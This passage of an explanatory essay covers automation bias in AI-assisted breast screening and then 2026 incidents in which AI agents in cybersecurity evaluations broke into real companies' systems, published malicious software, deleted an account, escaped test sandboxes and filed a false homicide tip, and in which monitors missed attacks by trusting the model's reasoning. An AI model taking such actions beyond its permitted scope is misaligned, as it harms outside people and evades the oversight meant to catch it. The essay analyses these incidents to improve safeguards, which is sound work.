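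Radiologists may be more likely to miss a cancer when the AI risk score is low. At 50 examinations an hour, the pace that Lång and colleagues assume, a radiologist reading only examinations scored 1 to 7 would find one cancer every 100 hours. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor who studies visual search, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people miss more cancers as cancers become rarer.

The trial's designers deliberately accepted some risk of automation bias. They wanted low scores to make radiologists less likely to recall healthy women, and high scores to make them look more closely. This bias is useful as long as the scores are usually right. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely on AI too much once studies have shown it to be safe, and a trial that enrolled women for 20 months can't rule that out.

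### The German study

PRAIM was larger than MASAI, with 461,818 women, 119 radiologists and 12 screening sites in Germany. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, describe how the AI helped radiologists without replacing either of the two readers. The AI tagged 57% of examinations as "normal". It also had a "safety net", which appeared only if a radiologist had judged an examination unsuspicious and the AI had rated it highly suspicious. The safety net showed the radiologist the suspicious area, and the radiologist could change the decision or keep it.

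In the AI group, radiologists saw this alert 2,233 times and accepted it 1,077 times, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They also found 20 cancers in examinations that the AI had tagged as normal. Showing the alert only after the radiologist has decided resembles the answer-first procedure that reduced overreliance in experiments with volunteers.

In the study, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and recalled slightly fewer women with AI. But the study wasn't randomized. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the cases tagged normal in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because that software had better tools for difficult images. As a result, the group without AI had a higher proportion of suspicious cases.

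Eisemann and colleagues learned of this during the study and changed their analysis to compensate, giving the most weight to examinations that could easily have ended up in either group. Before the correction, the rates were 6.4 and 6.0, a difference of 8%. Afterwards the difference was 18%, so more than half of the reported benefit depends on the correction. The correction is reasonable, and the researchers found almost no effect when they tested it on a placebo comparison. But it can adjust only for differences that they knew about and measured, whereas random assignment also tends to balance the others. The study also has no results yet on interval cancers, and in situ cancers made up about 0.6 of the one additional cancer per 1,000 women. PRAIM is useful evidence that AI can work at many sites with different machines, but weaker evidence of how much AI helps.

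Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged as normal, less than the 20 seconds per name an Israeli officer described. A short review can work here because the images contain most of the evidence a radiologist needs, and a second radiologist also looks at them. The follow-up will show more clearly how many cancers the radiologists missed at that speed.

### When the AI is wrong

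A trial of a good program can't show what happens when its advice is bad. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. A supposed AI suggested a category for each one. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

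| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time after bad advice from the AI. The size of the effect is uncertain because, as Diagnostic Imaging notes, the researchers did not test how the radiologists performed without AI. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard for anyone. A wrong category also doesn't always lead to a wrong decision about recalling the patient.

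*Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, later filled the gap. It tested ten readers from Britain's national screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read the mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a real commercial AI program. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI. When the AI raised false alarms, the readers correctly cleared more of the healthy women with it (39%) than without it (21%). The results appeared in July 2026 and are summarised in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

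*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, a 2025 eye-tracking experiment, found that radiologists using AI support detected cancer more accurately and spent less time looking at the rest of the breast. They also looked slightly less intently at the cancers the AI had missed. Focusing on the places the AI marks probably helps when it has marked the right place and hurts when it has marked nothing.

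People can also defer too much to each other. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers were more likely to overturn a wrong first opinion if it came from an AI than from a colleague. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8% versus 85.0%), because its first opinions included more false alarms.

These experiments don't contradict MASAI, because they included many AI errors on purpose. Suppose readers find 74% of cancers without AI. With AI, they find 85% of the cancers it flags but only 39% of those it misses. All the numbers in this example are invented except the 39%. If the AI flags 90 of 100 cancers, readers find about 80 in total (90 × 0.85 + 10 × 0.39), more than the 74 they would find alone. If it flags only 70, they find about 71. A program that works well in one hospital could therefore do harm in another where it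 misses more cancers. Radiologists there might not notice, since they would be missing the same ones.

### Why screening can be tested and a strike often can't

| | Breast screening | Air strike | One-off decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the question always the same? | Yes | Only partly | No |
| Are there many similar cases? | Yes | Sometimes, in a large campaign | No |
| Do the checkers learn the outcome? | Usually, within about two years | Often not | Perhaps, but only once |
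| Is there time for more evidence before serious harm? | Usually | For planned attacks, but often not for others | It depends |

A radiologist looks for signs of cancer in an image, and a biopsy can usually confirm whether cancer is present. A targeting team may need to know what a building is used for, which can change while the building looks almost the same. Unlike a tumour, an enemy can also learn what the software looks for and disguise a target.

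The MASAI trial needed about 100,000 women because fewer than two in 1,000 develop an interval cancer. An army would need far fewer cases if its errors were more common and it could recognise them afterwards. Sweden's cancer registry records a woman's diagnosis even if the AI and the radiologists cleared her. Armed forces have no comparable record, least of all for the targets they rejected.

Screening leaves time to catch mistakes because a woman who is recalled has further tests, such as an ultrasound scan, which can expose an error in the mammogram before anyone operates. A false alarm still causes anxiety and sometimes an unnecessary biopsy, but once a strike has hit the wrong house, no further test can prevent the harm.

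A one-off decision may be impossible to test this way even when there is plenty of time. If a government asks an AI whether a rival is about to invade, it can spend a month checking the answer, but it doesn't have 100,000 similar crises to split between two procedures. Even if the answer turns out to be right, one success is weak evidence of how often the procedure fails.

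## AI agents that acted on real systems in 2026

An AI agent acts on its own judgments, unlike mammography software, which gives a radiologist one judgment and stops. The agent runs a command or fills in a web form, reads the result and chooses the next step, often hundreds of times before anyone looks at its work. In 2026, several agents took such steps on strangers' computers and websites.

A single approval at the end may come too late, because an agent can do harm along the way. In one test, Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, took about 1,880 actions. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of going beyond what the task allowed, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.999¹⁸⁸⁰, or about 85%. But a reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each action would need almost 16 hours to approve them all.

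### How a test network came to be online

Before releasing a model, Anthropic switches off some of the model's usual safeguards and tests how well it can attack computers. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model must break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how models doing these exercises entered the systems of three real organisations. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and a long analysis of what went wrong.

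An outside company, Irregular, built the exercises. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other. A connection was open, so the models did not need to break out. In an incident disclosed nine days before Anthropic's, OpenAI's models had exploited a previously unknown flaw to escape an isolated test environment and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

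Human staff made the first mistaken identification when they took an open network for a sealed one. Nobody had properly checked every route out of it before the tests began. The staff then told the models in the prompt that the network was sealed, and the models had some reason to believe this.

| Model | Mistake about the target | What it did | Why it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Took an outsider's machine for part of the exercise | Gained control of the machine and read one person's data | Reached its usage limit |
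| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | Assumed a real company was a target because its name nearly matched the fictional one | Copied user data and, in at least one run, deleted an account | Lost access, in the run Anthropic studied most closely |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Took the internet for a simulation | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Ran out of time |
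| Unreleased research model | Took neighbouring machines for other contestants' targets | Broke into one company's system | Recognised the company as real |

Nobody noticed these incidents when they happened. Anthropic found the January Opus 4.6 run in August. It found the other incidents, the earliest of which dated from April, on 24 July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted a review. The two victims Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July had not detected anything either.

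### How the models weighed the evidence

Statements about what a model "concluded" refer to its chain of thought, the text it writes while working out what to do, which can be misleading. In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had believed the systems were simulated, but in September it withdrew the claim as too strong.

Mythos 5 encountered genuine security certificates, real web addresses and working defences against bots. Early on, it wrote that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. When security companies' scanners installed the package, Mythos 5 took the scanners for scripted actors.

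Researchers later showed separate copies of the model the output from the run, one piece at a time. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised evidence that the systems were real only three times, in about 1% of its actions. It could read the evidence correctly, but seldom did so during a task that depended on misreading it.

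The strike cell in Kabul mistook ordinary errands for evidence of a bomb. Mythos 5 had much better evidence that the internet was real, but explained it away as a sign of a good simulation. If there is no limit to how realistic a simulation can be, no observation can count against the theory that the internet is simulated.

Researchers replayed the moment when the model settled on its plan, adding clearer signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it carried on about 45% of the time with or without these signs. After an outright statement that the host was on the public internet, the model no longer used its original route, but it still looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

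Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. When researchers paused the run at various points and questioned it, it said in 89% of answers that the company was real and in 75% that it had permission to enter the company's system. In targeting terms, it passed positive identification but failed validation. When researchers added a record that showed a long-established business, it still engaged with the system in 67% of replays, compared with 69% before. A notice on the system forbidding access reduced this to 23%, nearly all of it just reading, and a note from the operator reduced it to zero. When researchers asked who had given it permission and whether that permission covered a real company's system, it conceded every time that it had none.

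The research model did at least test whether the internet was real, but it concluded that it was inside a complete replica. It stopped much later, when it recognised a real company. In July, Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that this might be a sign that more advanced models behave better. But when researchers replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original run was probably lucky.

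All these figures come from Anthropic's study of its own models, and other language models graded many of the answers. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparisons between replays are more reliable than the absolute rates. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript so that outsiders can check that case. It has also agreed to an independent investigation by the evaluation organisation METR.

In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The test is designed to provoke misconduct, so these rates don't predict ordinary use. The newer models took these actions only after writing that the environment was fake, which was true in this test.

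### Unintended actions on real websites

Cutting the test network off from the internet would not solve the whole problem, because many agents need it to be useful. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests in which Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended exercise and affected real people and organisations.

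In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and evaded limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far did very little harm.

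On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks and performing them on randomly chosen web pages when it filled in a form on a site about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about one of them. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the Philadelphia police learned of the false tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. Anthropic itself took more than two months to discover it, according to Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

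Fortunately, the tip was marked as spam and the site never forwarded it to detectives, but a spam filter is a poor defence against a model that writes well. It would have been more sensible for a reviewer to check the tip just before the agent submitted it. The reviewer would only have needed to ask whether the sender knew anything about a murder.

Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). This prevents similar accidents during those tests, but it also makes the tests less like the work customers give to agents, so some faults may now appear only after release.

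### What approval by users adds

Many agents ask permission before doing something risky. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of these requests. It had also found that experienced users let the agent run without asking in over 40% of sessions, about twice the share for new users, but interrupted it more often. Users seem to move from approving each step to watching for trouble, which is reasonable if they pay attention.

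A 93% approval rate doesn't by itself prove that users have stopped paying attention. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests are harmful. A careful user who rejects those 20 and 50 harmless ones approves 93%. A bored user who rejects 70 at random also approves 93%, but lets through about 19 of the 20 harmful ones. Planting some harmful requests in a safe setting would tell these users apart.

The wish for fewer interruptions can also affect how developers train an agent. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first version's training included exercises designed to teach limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. The second version's training left out these exercises and penalised unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it for release. Anthropic now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake that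 probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

Developers now let software approve some agent actions. Anthropic says that a program checks each action by its browser agent before the action runs, and that flagged actions are blocked or held until the user approves them. Claude Code has a similar filter, called auto mode, which brings in the user after blocking three actions in a row. To see what such checks would have done, Anthropic ran auto mode on three of the incidents, along with a monitor that reads transcripts afterwards.

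| Incident | Actions that auto mode would have blocked | Actions that the later monitor would have flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | About 1% |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | About 50% during the attack |
| Research model | 7% | Some, but only because the model described the harm |

The monitor missed the Mythos 5 attack because it relied on the model's reasoning, which described everything as simulated. When researchers showed it only the actions and results, it flagged about 50%. This is a shared-source error, and hiding the reasoning made the check more independent. But the same change would have weakened the check in the research model's case, where the monitor flagged only the reasoning. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would cover both cases at roughly double the cost.

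The same weakness could affect Anthropic's search for other incidents. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts, which a simple filter had picked from 481 million, and found the four known incidents again but no others as serious. That is encouraging, but an attack is easier to find when the transcript contains an admission of harm than when it contains a plausible excuse.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes other changes, including a new program that now ends a test and alerts a person if the model tries to escape or unexpectedly reaches the internet. Anthropic also wants its own staff and outside testers to verify before every test that the network is sealed and the task can be solved. It wants each prompt to state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access").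 This is a good change because an instruction still applies if the staff are wrong about the network.

People still have to respond properly to the alerts. In a separate review of flawed training exercises, Anthropic found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automatic warnings as false alarms.

### More software flaws than people can repair

Agents can also overwhelm people even when their work is good. When an AI finds a flaw in a program, the maintainers, who are often volunteers, must confirm it, then write and test a fix. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November 2026 that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws listed as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of AI findings, and another 4,866 listed as reported to maintainers.

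Only about 4% of the total was therefore marked as fixed. Some of the other reports may have been recent, duplicated or wrong, and a repair can take time to appear in a ledger, so the figure doesn't show that maintainers ignored them. But if confirming and repairing each flaw took eight hours, the 4,866 would take about 20 people a full year, and in that time the agents could find thousands more.

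A targeting staff with too many nominations can set aside the unchecked ones, and the delay kills nobody. A software flaw stays open to attackers until someone repairs it, and attackers can also use AI to look for it. Holding back every unverified finding is therefore safe for air strikes but not for software.

The finder could do more of the checking instead. A report that includes a tested repair and a safe way to reproduce the fault would save maintainers much of the eight hours. They would still need to review the repair, because a model that misunderstands a program may make the same mistake in both the repair and its test. Limiting the number of reports would also help, provided the finder reports the most dangerous faults first.

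### Four checks borrowed from targeting

Human security testers already work under something like targeting rules. Before a penetration test, in which testers attack a client's systems to find weaknesses, the testers and the client agree in writing on what the testers may do. NIST, the American standards agency, calls this document the "rules of engagement" in a 2008 guide. It normally lists the systems that testers may attack, those they must leave alone, the dates, the permitted methods and whom to call if something goes wrong. The testers then don't need fresh permission for each step.

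None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents said which systems were in scope. A list of permitted addresses could have prevented the Opus 4.7 attack, because it would have contained only the practice machine, whereas two companies can share a name. Anthropic thinks clear scope rules would probably have kept Claude off the internet. That may be too hopeful for a run of 1,880 actions if the rules appear only at the beginning. In replays near Mythos 5's harmful actions, a scope reminder stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. A rule given at the start might work better than a reminder given to a model that is already misbehaving, but nobody should rely on it without a separate program to enforce it.

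Four practices from targeting could add to such rules. The table estimates what they would have done in the 2026 incidents.

| Practice | Would probably have caught | Would have missed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the target again just before acting | Opus 4.7's attack, if the question was about permission | Attacks where the checker also thought the network was sealed | A short pause before risky actions |
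| Keep a list of forbidden systems | The false tip and the malicious upload | Companies that nobody thought to list | Upkeep and some blocked legitimate work |
| Put an expiry date on findings and permissions | The two runs that went astray after losing their targets | The Mythos 5 plan, which the model chose within 70 actions | Repeated checks and some unfinished tests |
| Require higher approval for greater possible harm | The false tip, the upload and the deleted account | Theft of data that looks like ordinary reading | Reviewers' time |

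Confirming the target works only if the check uses a different source of information from the one the agent used. A human supervisor might well have approved the Mythos 5 upload, because Anthropic's staff also thought the network was sealed. A record of the network traffic would have shown that it wasn't. A program outside the model could compare each destination with the permitted list in a fraction of a second, just as a computer could have compared the Kunduz hospital's coordinates with the no-strike list.

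A list of forbidden systems suits agents that can't be given a list of permitted ones. In a closed exercise with a few practice machines, it is simpler and safer to list what the agent may access and forbid everything else. But when an agent browses the web for a customer, nobody knows in advance which sites it will need. Its list could forbid submitting anything to police tip lines, emergency services or courts without a person's approval, though, like the military's no-strike list, it would protect only the places someone had remembered to include.

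An expiry date on permission to attack would have helped most where the original target disappeared. The research model's practice machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, but the task continued, and the model looked for another target. If the permission had ended with the machine, the run would have ended too. Letting a model give up also helps. When researchers gave the research model a way to do so without penalty, it gave up within four turns of losing its target in every replay. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the test software prevented it.

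For software flaws, expiry should trigger a new test instead of removing the finding, because the flaw may still be there. This differs from a strike list, where removing a target spares it from attack. A program could rerun the test whenever the code changes and close the report only if the flaw is gone, which would also clear some old reports from the queue.

The fourth practice, tying approval to possible harm, would make human review practical. Suppose 20 of the 1,880 actions involved publishing, deleting, paying or using someone else's password. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each of those 20 would need 100 minutes, rather than the almost 16 hours needed to glance at all 1,880. The agent should not decide which actions are serious, because Mythos 5 would have described publishing the package as harmless.

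*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) suggests a related system for Brazil's armed forces. The system is only a design so far. Agents would have different amounts of freedom in administrative, strategic, operational and tactical work, and a person would have to approve anything that could affect operations or weapons. Sorting agents by type of work is simple, but it can misjudge the danger. For example, filling in a web form sounds administrative, but the form may be a murder tip. Sorting by what each action could do would be safer.

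Braga and colleagues also propose measuring how often people overrule the agent and how long they take to approve its recommendations. These are good measures and would reveal a reviewer who accepts everything in three seconds, but not one who waits five minutes before accepting everything. The armed forces would therefore also need to test reviewers with planted errors.
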